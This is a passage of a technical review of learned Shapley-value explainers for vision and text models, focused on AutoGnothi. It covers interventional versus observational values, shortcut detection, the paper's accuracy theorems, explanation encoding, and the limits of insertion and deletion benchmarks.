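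Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using data on 25,535 Americans. The model had four inputs, including age and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the features to be explained, its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was nonzero because BMI is correlated with the inputs the model uses.

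They then looked at two uses of Shapley values. The first was a bank that explains its decisions to loan applicants. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and measured how far the model's predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This is good evidence that observational values can lead an applicant to change features that make no difference to the prediction. However, like Janzing and colleagues' experiments, the test favours interventional values because the model was linear, so setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds of default by exactly its interventional value.

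The second use was a search for genes that affect how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Here the observational ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it credited those the model had dropped. A biologist cares about the genes and would accept any other model that predicts equally well. Chen and colleagues call the interventional values "true to the model" and the observational ones "true to the data".

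A search for shortcuts looks more like the bank's problem, because the engineer wants to know about one particular network. Chen and colleagues say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

#### The case for staying near the data

The strongest objection to interventional values is that they depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits. To hide some pixels of a digit, the interventional method replaces them with pixels from other digits, and the result doesn't look like a digit. The neural network wasn't trained on such images, so its outputs for them may be close to arbitrary. The Shapley values average these outputs with the meaningful ones.

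They show the damage in an experiment where the correct explanation is known. Each of 10,000 artificial data points had 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give the five largest values to the first five features. The interventional explanations failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The observational explanations failed far less often. The interventional failures came from splicing, which mixes features from different points into combinations whose features disagree, and the detector correctly reports these as outliers.

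An outlier detector is an especially hard case for the interventional method because it is designed to check whether the features fit together. A bird classifier may work quite well on a waterbird against a strange background. The objection still applies to medical images with 196 patches, where nearly every coalition produces a collage of two patients. Replacing a tag with the empty corner of another radiograph gives a believable image, but replacing half a knee joint does not.

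Frye and colleagues also argue that interventional values can hide bias. They trained a network on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the people. The interventional value of sex fell to zero, but the observational values stayed similar. They conclude that the retrained network still depended on sex through other features that reveal it. A company could use this technique to make a biased model look fair.

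Whether that zero is a mistake depends on what counts as bias. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, holds that a model treats groups equally only if its logic doesn't depend on group membership, directly or indirectly. Under this definition, the census network is still biased, and the observational values correctly credit sex. In the hospital example, if the network relies on the knee joint and arthritic knees happen to carry a tag more often, observational credit for the tag would be a false alarm, because the engineer has nothing to fix.

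#### Where the disagreement lies

Two models that give the same outputs on all the data always get the same observational values. Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage, because changing a model's formula without changing its predictions leaves the explanation the same. It is also the central weakness of observational values for finding shortcuts. If every waterbird in the data is on water, the clean model and the shortcut model give the same outputs and therefore get the same observational values. The models differ only when the bird and background conflict, and a user may first see such a case after deployment.

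The choice between the two scores depends on how much weight to give inputs that are rare or missing in the data. When O alone is visible, the observational score gives conflict cases a weight of 5%, their actual frequency among waterbirds, while the interventional score gives them 50%. At 95% agreement, conflict cases exist and the model's response to them is meaningful, so the objection about unrealistic inputs is weak. The objection is stronger at 100% agreement, because no real photo can show which feature the model uses and the interventional score depends entirely on constructed images. Even then, a carefully edited photo of a waterbird on land is better than no evidence.

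Observational values also become less informative about the model as the model improves. Frye and colleagues show that if a model outputs the true probability of the label given the full input, the observational score for a coalition is the true probability of the label given only the visible features, so it contains nothing specific to the model. They checked this with survey data on drug use, where a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They also trained 1,024 forests, one for each coalition of answers, and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results matched the observational values of the original forest. Observational values can help find spurious correlations in a dataset, but they cannot show which of them the model uses as shortcuts.

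In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) support the observational side by arguing that averaging hidden features over their conditional distribution is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the bird example, the shortcut model's average output among photos with a waterbird is 0.95, so a score of 0.50 for "waterbird visible, background unknown" is wrong as a prediction of the model's output. Janzing and colleagues could accept this and reply that they are measuring an effect rather than predicting the output.

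*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which includes the causal relations between features, so setting a feature also changes the features it causes. Suppose the species determines where the bird is photographed. Setting O to waterbird then makes water more likely, so the shortcut model's values match the observational ones, 0.275 for B and 0.225 for O. But setting the background doesn't change the species, so B gets 0 for the clean model and the false alarm disappears. If instead a third factor causes both features, as when a hospital has more sick patients and also tags its images, setting one doesn't change the other, and all the values equal the interventional ones.

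The method can also divide a feature's value into direct and indirect parts. The shortcut model's 0.225 for O would be entirely indirect, so the engineer could see that the model doesn't use the bird itself. However, someone has to supply the causal relations, which is feasible for a tag and a diagnosis but hard to imagine for 196 patches of a radiograph.

### What a learned explainer should learn

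The explainer's training doesn't require observational values, because its loss works with any set of coalition scores. Jethani and colleagues tested this on bank marketing data with 17 features. They trained FastSHAP with surrogate scores, interventional scores, and scores from a fixed baseline, where typical values replace the hidden features. FastSHAP was accurate in all three cases, and the sampling methods needed at least 200 model evaluations to match it. They made the surrogate the default for speed and because they wanted explanations to reflect the information that a feature carries. AutoGnothi and ViT Shapley both use a surrogate, so their target values are observational.

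One could instead train a side network on interventional scores. For each coalition, the backbone would run on a set of collages, and the average output would replace the surrogate's score. This would remove the errors from the surrogate's training. With 100 background images and AutoGnothi's 16 coalitions per training image, each training image would require 1,600 runs of the backbone, compared with 16 runs of the surrogate in the present method. The backbone would also have to produce sensible outputs for the collages, which the standard vision transformer was not trained on.

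A fixed baseline takes less compute, but it can miss a feature's influence when the input and the baseline share that feature's value. Suppose the baseline photo is a landbird on land, with both features at 0. For a waterbird on land, the shortcut model outputs 0 for every coalition, so both features get a value of zero even though the background caused the model to misclassify the bird.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight value functions by training the same kind of learned explainer on each. It used five tabular datasets, including loan applications and card fraud, and computed reference values separately for each value function. The explainer's top feature matched the reference in 80% of cases with interventional values, but in only 63% with observational ones. Observational values may be harder to learn because they depend on the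 correlations in the data as well as on the model. But the researchers estimated them from only 100 background points, giving more weight to similar points, so some of the difficulty may come from noisy targets. A surrogate might have done better, and the results might differ for images.

If an explainer gives O a value of 0.225 for the shortcut model, its error is zero against observational reference values and 0.225 against interventional ones. An explanation that gives nearly half the credit to a feature the model never used will therefore get a perfect score on a benchmark that takes its reference values from the explainer's own surrogate.

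## Theory: how far the accuracy guarantee reaches

*Gnothi Seauton* claims "theoretically guaranteed self-interpretability". The guarantee consists of two theorems. The one for the surrogate is wrong as printed. The one for the explainer is sound, but it bounds only the explainer's average error, which conflict cases are usually too rare to affect much.

### The surrogate's theorem

The first theorem concerns a surrogate after t steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a network's weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

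E [ D( f(x) ‖ g(xₛ) ) ] ≤ (1/2μ) · (1 − μα)ᵗ · ( L(β₀) − L* )

The left side is the surrogate's loss, which is its average divergence from the backbone's prediction for the full image. On the right, α is the step size, L(β₀) is the initial loss, L* is the lowest loss training can reach, and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The right side shrinks to zero as t grows. Taken literally, the theorem means that a surrogate with enough training can reproduce the backbone's full-image prediction from any coalition.

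No surrogate can do that in general, because the hidden patches could contain many things. In the earlier example of ten images that share their visible patches, even the best possible output, 0.66, has an average divergence of about 0.20.

The proof in Appendix B contains a more sensible inequality:

L(βₜ) − L* ≤ (1 − μα)ᵗ · ( L(β₀) − L* )

Here the excess loss, the part above L*, shrinks to zero. The next steps of the proof drop L* from the left side and add the factor 1/(2μ) to the right without explaining either change. The resulting bound can fail even at t = 0, before training starts. If μ is at least 1/2 and L* is above zero, it implies that the starting loss is less than itself, which is impossible.

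The corrected version still needs the loss to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction as the weights change. This doesn't follow from the appendix's argument that KL divergence is convex in the surrogate's output and that the output varies smoothly with the weights. Swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output. If the loss were strongly convex, the weights halfway between these two versions would give a lower loss than either. But at that midpoint the two units are identical, which normally makes the network worse.

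The theorem's inequality does not compare a side network with a fully trained surrogate, although *Gnothi Seauton* presents it as a guarantee that the first can match the second. L* is the lowest loss the network being trained can reach, so it may be higher for a narrower network. The experiments are better evidence that a side network can match the surrogate. On masked Imagenette images, AutoGnothi's ViT-base surrogate was 99.6% accurate and ViT Shapley's was 99.4%. On the MURA X-rays, the figures were 81.4% and 82.3%. Similar accuracy doesn't ensure similar Shapley values, though, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest and Shapley values depend on the scores themselves.

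### The explainer's theorem

The second theorem limits the distance between the explainer's output and the exact Shapley values, φᵥ:

E [ ‖ φ(x, y; θ) − φᵥ(x | y) ‖ ] ≤ √( 2 · H(d − 1) · ( L(θ) − L* ) )

The double bars denote the square root of the summed squared errors over all patches. H(d − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(d − 1), and L* is now the loss of the exact Shapley values. L* is rarely zero, because adding up single-feature values can't reproduce every coalition's score. In the knee example, the exact values of 0.65 and 0.15 miss the gains of 0.70 and 0.20 by 0.05 each, so L* is 0.0025.

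This proof works because the loss is a quadratic function of the explainer's outputs. Its curvature depends only on the number of features, so the complicated relation between weights and outputs doesn't matter. The appendix first shows that the mean squared error is at most 2 · H(d − 1) times the excess loss, then takes a square root. The bound on the mean squared error is actually an equality, because the efficiency constraint makes the errors on an image add up to zero, and the loss has the same curvature in every direction that keeps the total fixed.

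The knee example confirms this. If the explainer swaps the two values, its loss rises from 0.0025 to 0.2525, an excess of 0.25. With two features, H(1) = 1, so the formula gives a squared error of 0.50. Each value is wrong by 0.50, so the actual squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which matches the formula.

The theorem doesn't show that training will make the excess loss small. It applies to any explainer that satisfies the efficiency constraint, even one whose values are otherwise random, which would have a large excess loss. It therefore can't show that a side network will explain as well as a larger one. Calculating a numerical guarantee from the theorem also requires L*, and estimating L* takes the slow computation that the explainer was supposed to replace.

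The exact values in the theorem are also computed from the surrogate's scores. Suppose nearly all arthritic knees in the data carry the tag, so the surrogate gives the joint alone a score of 0.75, while the knee network gives it 0.30. The exact values for the surrogate are then 0.425 for the tag and 0.375 for the joint, and an explainer that outputs them has no error under the theorem. More generally, a Shapley value averages differences between two scores, so if each score can be wrong by up to 0.02, each value can be wrong by up to 0.04.

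### Rare cases

Suppose an explainer for 196 patches has an excess loss of 0.001. H(195) is about 5.85, so the theorem limits the average error to 0.108. An explainer would have this error if it moved 0.077 of credit from the tag's patch to a patch showing the joint and got every other patch right. An error of that size matters because, in the bird example, the observational values for the clean and shortcut models differed by only 0.05 on an ordinary photo.

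A bound on the average error also allows much larger errors in a small group. If conflict cases make up 5% of the data and the explainer is perfect on everything else, the theorem allows a mean error of 0.108/0.05 = 2.16 on the conflict cases. That limit excludes almost nothing, since the error is only 1.41 when one patch raises a prediction from 0 to 1 and the explainer gives all the credit to a different patch.

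The squared error from the proof gives a tighter limit. Its average over the whole dataset is 0.0117, so its average over the 5% group is at most 0.234, and the mean error in that group is at most 0.48. The table shows both limits for groups of different sizes, and how much credit could move from the tag to the joint under the tighter limit.

| Group's share of the data | Limit from the theorem | Limit from the squared error | Credit that could move |
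|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.077 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 2.16 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 10.8 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

For a healthy knee with a tag, the correct values are 0.60 for the tag and 0 for the joint. Moving 0.34 from the tag to the joint changes them to 0.26 and 0.34, so the shortcut no longer looks like the main reason for the prediction. An explainer could make this mistake on every conflict case, explain the other 95% of images perfectly, and have an excess loss of exactly 0.001. Keeping the shift below 0.05 in a group of this size would require an excess loss of about 0.00002.

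The choice of class creates another gap in the guarantee. The loss as printed in *Gnothi Seauton* pairs each image with its true label, so a tagged healthy knee enters the average with the label "healthy". But the engineer wants to know why the network predicted arthritis, and the theorem doesn't cover that explanation. With two classes, reversing the signs of the values for "healthy" gives the values for "arthritis". This doesn't work with ten classes, so the theorem might not cover the explanation for a wrong prediction.

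FastSHAP avoids this gap because Jethani and colleagues draw the class uniformly at random. But in a ten-class problem, the explanation of any one class receives only a tenth of each image's weight. For a group with 5% of the images, this raises the tighter limit on the error in that explanation from 0.48 to about 1.5.

### Explaining hidden patches from a complete image

Shapley values depend on how the output changes when patches are removed. AutoGnothi's explainer has to predict those changes from a single run of the backbone on the complete image. The activations from that run may not contain enough information.

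Suppose a network outputs 0.90 if it detects a tag or an arthritic joint, and 0.10 otherwise. For a tagged arthritic knee, either feature alone is enough to produce 0.90, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.40. For a tagged healthy knee, the tag gets 0.80 and the joint gets 0. The network outputs 0.90 for both knees. If its later blocks retain only the prediction, their activations are the same for both knees, and an explainer that reads only those blocks has to give both knees the same Shapley values.

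If 95% of tagged knees are arthritic, the values with the lowest squared error are the weighted averages, 0.42 for the tag and 0.38 for the joint. Each value is off by only 0.02 for the arthritic knees but by 0.38 for the healthy ones, where the joint gets credit for evidence that isn't there.

Froyo, the variant with only an explanation head on top of the frozen backbone, comes close to this situation. It scored worse than AutoGnothi on both insertion (0.038 lower, where higher is better) and deletion (0.141 higher, where lower is better). AutoGnothi's side network also takes input from the earlier blocks, where the joint is probably still clearly detectable, but it has to learn how a much larger model would respond without that joint.

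*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example of a learned explainer failing on a single input. The explainer, an existing method, calculates each word's Shapley value as a linear function of a language model's activations for that word. The model had classified a lukewarm pizza review as negative. A slow, high-quality computation credited "not amazing", but the learned explainer highlighted "Better than" instead, with a mean squared error of 0.31. A linear function is much simpler than AutoGnothi's side network, so the failure shows only that reading a frozen model's activations doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

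They propose detecting such failures either by training several explainers from different random starting points and flagging inputs where the explainers disagree, or by training another network to predict the explainer's error, using sampled Shapley values for comparison. For flagged inputs, their method mixes the explainer's output with a new estimate from sampling, which reduced the error on the pizza review to 0.07.

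Disagreement between explainers is a good sign of random error but a poor test for bias. In the example with the tagged knees, every well-trained explainer that reads only the later blocks would output 0.42 and 0.38, so they would not disagree. The error-predicting network has a better chance of detecting bias because it is trained on comparisons with the model itself. But for language models, its input is an average of the model's activations. If these activations are the same for both kinds of knee, the network can't show which explanation to distrust.

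### The spurious feature as a cue

An explainer can also have enough information and fail to use it. If most tagged knees have similar Shapley values, the explainer can achieve a low loss by recognising the tag and outputting a typical map for tagged knees. It would then be relying on a shortcut, even if the backbone did not.

In the bird example, the clean model outputs 1 for a waterbird and ignores the background. Suppose the explainer learns from interventional scores. The correct values for a waterbird on water are 0.50 for the bird and 0 for the background, and for a landbird on water they are −0.50 and 0. If the explainer uses only the background, its best estimate of the bird's value in a photo with water is the average over all such photos, 0.95 × 0.50 − 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.45.

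On a landbird photo, the two values must add up to −0.50. The efficiency correction therefore subtracts 0.95 from the total, half from each feature, which leaves −0.025 for the bird and −0.475 for the background. An engineer would conclude that the network relies heavily on the background, but the network ignores it and only the explainer relies on it. The observational scores that AutoGnothi uses lead to errors of the same size. The output would be −0.25 for each feature, while the correct observational values are −0.725 for the bird and 0.225 for the background.

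This explainer's error is only 0.067 averaged over all photos, compared with 0.67 on the conflict cases. Using the bird as well would lower the loss, so ideal training would remove the problem. Real training might stop before that, because almost all the remaining improvement comes from one photo in twenty. AutoGnothi's training order may increase the risk, because the side network learns to classify before it learns to explain.

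### Explanations that encode the prediction

Other kinds of learned explainer have a more serious version of this problem. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) studied methods that jointly train a selector network, which picks out the important features of an input, and a predictor network, which predicts the label from those features alone. With one of these methods, L2X, the selector chose a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor still identified 96% of the digits. A single pixel's value doesn't contain enough information to do that. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position, which the predictor had learned to decode.

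They prove that the training objective favours this. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises every extra feature, then the best solution never selects more than one feature per input. They also prove that these methods can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of death. The selector can pick the right scan and omit the blood test, because the choice of scan already reveals the blood test's result.

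This proof doesn't carry over to FastSHAP, ViT Shapley or AutoGnothi, because they train the surrogate first, on randomly chosen coalitions. The surrogate isn't trained on the explainer's output, so it can't learn to interpret a code in it. In the FastSHAP paper, Jethani and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the explainer with the lowest loss outputs exact Shapley values, so a code would only raise the loss. The explainer in the bird example therefore produces the typical map because it hasn't reached the best solution, whereas L2X produces a code when it is fully optimized.

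#### Testing for encoding

Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X to detect encoding. It trains an evaluator to predict the label from random subsets of features, then applies it to the features an explanation selects. Since the evaluator isn't trained on the explanations, it can't have learned their encoding.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, formally define an explanation as encoding if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label even after accounting for those features' values. They prove that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But explanations restricted to a few features may be unable to reach that score, and among these, an encoding explanation can score higher than one that does not encode.

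Their example has three features, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label matches a with 90% probability when c = 1, and matches b with 90% probability when c = 0. An explanation that shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 is encoding, because the choice reveals c. Someone who sees only the value of a can predict the label with 70% accuracy, but someone who also knows why a was chosen can reach 90%. This explanation scores −0.44 on EVAL-X, which uses the average log-probability of the label. An explanation that always shows c encodes nothing but scores worse, at −0.69.

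*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easily EVAL-X can be fooled. The researchers took a model's predicted labels for film reviews and selected words generally associated with those labels, without consulting the model further. Ten words were enough for an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, above the cutoff for detecting encoding. Puli and colleagues propose a stricter test, STRIPE-X, and prove that it always ranks explanations that don't encode above those that do.

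Shapley values can create the same problem if the engineer looks only at the highest ones. For a model that outputs the true probabilities in the three-feature example, the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 has exact Shapley values of 0.30 for a, −0.10 for b and 0.20 for c, so the full explanation shows that c matters. But the feature with the highest Shapley value for the predicted class is always a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, so showing only that feature reproduces the encoding explanation above. If c were a hospital tag that determined which part of a radiograph the network used, the explanation would show the engineer only that part, without the tag.

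#### Label leakage

Selecting only the top features can also exaggerate the evidence for a class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage, and it affects any method that calculates separate values for each class, including SHAP and FastSHAP. They describe a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital, whose notes include "denies chest pain". The word "denies" counts against readmission, so an explanation of readmission ranks it low. Without that word, the notes seem to report chest pain, and the apparent risk rises to 80%.

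One paper proves that if the explanation uses the true label, the selected features can predict that label better than the full input does. Using the model's predicted label instead prevents this on average, but the explanation can still make the prediction look more certain than it was. The paper also proposes versions of SHAP and FastSHAP that measure each feature's effect on the probabilities of all classes together.

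This kind of leakage can occur even when the explainer computes Shapley values exactly. Showing the negative values as well as the positive ones would help, because "denies" would then appear as evidence against readmission. If the network wrongly classifies a tagged knee as arthritic, the negative values could show that the healthy joint counted against that classification, but too little.

#### Joint training without a code

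*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) is designed to prevent encoding while still training the selector and predictor together. Earlier methods usually replace an unselected feature with a fixed value such as zero, which the predictor can learn to recognise. Suppose a café's sales depend on different drinks in warm and cold weather. If the selector hid the temperature only on warm days, a zero would mean "warm", yet the temperature would appear unimportant on those days. Hide&Seek instead replaces hidden features with random values drawn from the data, which are much harder to use as a code.

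Complete protection against leakage would require replacement values that fit the visible features, as in the observational approach. Such values are hard to generate, so the method draws each feature's value separately. A predictor could in principle learn to spot the resulting mismatches, but Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

They also point out a drawback of training the predictor separately. It has to perform well on any subset of features, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. The same is true of AutoGnothi's surrogate, whose features are 196 patches.

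## Benchmarks and user tests of learned explainers

The accuracy guarantee doesn't establish how large AutoGnothi's errors actually are, so they have to be measured in experiments. *Gnothi Seauton* relies on two standard tests, insertion and deletion, which measure whether an explanation ranks an image's patches in a useful order. Neither test compares the explanation's values with reference Shapley values.

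### Insertion and deletion scores

The insertion test starts with every patch hidden and reveals patches step by step, from the highest value to the lowest. At each step, a model gives its probability for the class being explained, and the insertion score is the average of these probabilities. If the important patches come first, the probability rises early and the score is high. The deletion test starts with the complete image and hides patches in the same order, so a good explanation gets a low score.

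The researchers used 1,000 test samples each from Imagenette, MURA and Yelp, and 300 from Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs in 37 classes. On ViT-base with Imagenette, AutoGnothi's insertion score was 0.9874, compared with 0.9839 for ViT Shapley and 0.9578 for patches in random order. Its deletion score was 0.7954, compared with 0.8121 for ViT Shapley and 0.9584 for random order.

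Random order does so well because Imagenette's ten classes look very different, and a model trained on partly hidden images can recognise most of them from a handful of patches. A method can therefore beat random order by at most 0.04 on insertion. Deletion leaves more room for improvement, but the results vary widely from image to image. The spread around the mean was 0.2294 for AutoGnothi and 0.1768 for ViT Shapley, more than ten times the gap between their mean scores. If these spreads are standard deviations, the choice of images could plausibly account for the deletion gap, though probably not for the insertion gap. *Gnothi Seauton* gives no results for repeated training runs, so either gap could also come from the random starting point of training.

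| Model and dataset | Insertion, ViT Shapley | Insertion, AutoGnothi | Deletion, ViT Shapley | Deletion, AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny, Imagenette | 0.9824 | 0.9802 | 0.5243 | 0.5097 |
| ViT-small, Imagenette | 0.9828 | 0.9791 | 0.6865 | 0.6667 |
| ViT-base, Imagenette | 0.9839 | 0.9874 | 0.8121 | 0.7954 |
| ViT-large, Imagenette | 0.9843 | 0.9837 | 0.7646 | 0.6570 |
| ViT-base, Pets | 0.9422 | 0.9384 | 0.4958 | 0.4888 |
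| ViT-base, MURA, class "abnormal" | 0.9319 | 0.9292 | 0.4199 | 0.4116 |
| ViT-base, MURA, class "normal" | 0.4516 | 0.4563 | 0.0539 | 0.0581 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.9620 | 0.9588 | 0.1725 | 0.1004 |

The AutoGnothi paper claims that its method consistently achieves the best insertion and deletion scores, but ViT Shapley has the higher insertion score in six of the eight rows. On Pets, both have lower insertion scores than RISE, an older method that averages the results of many random masks and scores 0.9581. AutoGnothi has a better deletion score than ViT Shapley in seven rows. It would be fairer to say that a side network with about 2% of the trainable weights roughly matches ViT Shapley, which is still useful.

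A test can't separate good methods well if a random order nearly passes it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with other measures when it compared 13 attribution methods, none of them learned explainers, on eight vision models. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether hiding features with more credit changes the output more, barely distinguished the methods. Another measure compares highlighted regions with boxes drawn around objects. Some methods scored very well on it, but a check against pixel-level outlines showed that these scores came largely from saturation of the measure rather than accurate highlighting. The study also found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers, so older results may be a poor guide to explanations of transformers.

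An average over 1,000 images can also hide failures on conflict cases. Suppose 5% of the images are conflict cases and an explainer's insertion score drops by 0.07 on each of them. The overall average then falls by only 0.0035, which equals the gap between AutoGnothi and ViT Shapley on Imagenette. The example images in the paper's appendix don't help detect these failures, because they include only images that the backbone classified correctly. The paper describes AutoGnothi's maps as more accurate because they focus more clearly on the subject. That focus makes the maps plausible, but if the backbone relied on a shortcut, a faithful map would focus on the shortcut instead.

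### Scoring with the surrogate

Both tests need predictions for partly hidden images. The researchers took these from the surrogate, which also supplied the scores used to train the explainer. If the surrogate overstates a patch's importance and the explainer learns the same error, the tests count that error as correct.

In the bird example, the shortcut model outputs the background and ignores the bird. For the photo of a waterbird on water, the best possible surrogate gives 0.50 with everything hidden, 0.95 with only the bird visible, and 1 with the background visible. An explanation that ranks the background first gets an insertion score of (0.50 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.833, and one that ranks the bird first gets (0.50 + 0.95 + 1)/3 = 0.817. Naming the wrong feature lowers the score by only 0.017. With interventional scores, where the bird alone gives 0.50, the same mistake lowers it by 0.167,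 ten times as much.

If bird and background agreed in 99% of photos, the penalty for the wrong ranking would drop to 0.003, about the same as the difference in insertion score between AutoGnothi and ViT Shapley. If a real surrogate slightly overrated the bird, so that the bird alone scored higher than the background alone, the wrong ranking would get the better score.

Surrogate scoring separates right from wrong rankings much better in conflict cases, where the bird and background suggest different classes. For a waterbird on land, the shortcut model predicts a landbird. The surrogate's probability for that prediction is 0.50 with everything hidden, 0.05 with only the bird visible and 1 with the background visible. The insertion score is 0.833 if the explanation ranks the background first and 0.517 if it wrongly ranks the bird first. The difference is 0.317, compared with 0.017 when the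 bird and background agree. Reporting insertion scores separately for conflict cases would make surrogate scoring far more informative, but this requires knowing which images are conflict cases.

Insertion and deletion scores also depend only on how the explainer ranks the patches. An explainer that gives the hospital tag 0.65 and the joint 0.15 gets the same scores as one that gives them 0.41 and 0.39. Adding an equal amount to every patch, as the efficiency correction does, doesn't change either score. So the tests can't show whether a shortcut accounts for most of a prediction or only slightly more than the genuine evidence.

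The surrogates may also differ between methods. *Gnothi Seauton* refers to "the corresponding surrogate model", which could mean one surrogate for each backbone or one for each explainer. If ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi each used their own, a difference in their scores may come from the surrogates rather than the explanations.

The tests with side networks of different sizes suggest that this could have happened. As the reduction factor rose from 8 to 32, making the network smaller, the insertion score fell from 0.9874 to 0.9520, below the 0.9578 for random order, while the deletion score improved from 0.7954 to 0.5547. It would be strange for an explanation to be worse than random in one test and by far the best in the other. A weaker surrogate would produce this pattern because it loses confidence sooner when patches are missing, which lowers both scores whatever the order of the patches.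 A random-order score for each size of surrogate would show whether this is the cause.

#### Surrogates that beat the classifier

On Yelp, AutoGnothi's surrogate was more accurate than the classifier it imitates, and ViT Shapley's surrogate was the most accurate of the three, at 94.9%. According to the appendix, the researchers used the same 1,000 test reviews for all methods. If the accuracy figures come from those reviews, the classifier got 99 wrong, AutoGnothi's surrogate 72 and ViT Shapley's surrogate 51.

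AutoGnothi's surrogate must then have predicted the opposite label for at least 27 of the classifier's 99 mistakes, and ViT Shapley's for at least 48. An engineer looking for a shortcut most wants to understand those mistakes. If the surrogate still disagrees with the classifier when every word is visible, the explanation accounts for a probability below 0.5 for the class that the classifier predicted, though the explainer could still score well on insertion and deletion.

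How worrying this is depends on the cause. If AutoGnothi's surrogate kept information from the true labels, it could correct the mistakes that a shortcut causes, and so hide the shortcut. But surrogates also average the backbone's predictions over similar reviews, which can remove isolated mistakes without using the labels. A shortcut produces the same mistake in many similar reviews, so averaging should preserve that mistake. The accuracy figures can't distinguish the two causes. Comparing the surrogate's predictions with the classifier's, review by review, would at least show which mistakes disappear.

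### High scores through a different route

Insertion wouldn't be a complete test of faithfulness even if it were scored with the original model instead of the surrogate. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed this by building explanations optimized only to score well. For each image, they searched for masks that revealed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and maximized the network's score for its own prediction. Each mask lay inside the next larger one, and they averaged the masks into a single map.

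On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, these optimised maps got insertion scores of 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, two convolutional networks. The best of the standard attribution methods scored 0.487 and 0.566. But the optimised maps looked fragmented and had worse deletion scores than every other method in the comparison.

Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the masked images produced the prediction in the same way as the complete image. They ran the network on the complete image and switched off its feature channels one at a time, each time choosing the channel whose removal lowered the predicted probability most. They stopped when the probability fell below half its original value, then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. The optimised maps kept 79% of their insertion score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, while the comparison methods kept 36% to 46%. Switching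 off the same number of random channels made almost no difference. The optimised masks evidently produced the prediction through features that mattered little for the complete image, which the researchers call pathway rerouting.

With completely black images, unconstrained optimisation made the network output a requested class in at least 92.8% of trials on convolutional networks and 99.5% on the vision transformer DeiT-Small. The images had no content to explain, so the evidence for the class came from patterns that the optimisation had created.

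High insertion scores don't always involve rerouting. When Zhang and McMillan blocked changes that moved the network's internal activations away from their values on the complete image, the maps still beat the standard methods, with scores of 0.512 and 0.590. These maps kept only 36% and 42% of those scores when the important channels were off. The evidence from transformers is less clear. In a version of the test that hid important patches instead of channels, the optimised maps for DeiT-Small kept 45% of their score, slightly less than two established methods, although they still failed the black-image test.

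Learned Shapley explainers are less vulnerable to this exploit because they are trained to fit values to the scores of randomly chosen coalitions, not to search for masks that raise the prediction. A Shapley explanation also describes how the output changes when features are hidden, so a change in how the model computes that output wouldn't by itself make the values wrong. But AutoGnothi's surrogate has its own trainable weights and learns to predict from very few patches. It could learn to use evidence in a mostly hidden image that the backbone ignores in a complete one. The insertion test would then show that the patches are enough for the surrogate, but not that the backbone used them.

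### Comparison with reference Shapley values

Comparing an explainer's values with reference values measures its error directly, but this is very slow for vision transformers. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needs more than 100,000 samples per image to converge for such a model, or over 100 million evaluations for 1,000 images. In *Gnothi Seauton*, KernelSHAP appears only in the Yelp results, with an insertion score of 0.8894 and a deletion score of 0.4624, both much worse than AutoGnothi's. Since KernelSHAP gives the correct values when it runs for long enough, it probably had too few samples or hid words in a different way. If so, AutoGnothi's better scores are weak evidence of its accuracy.

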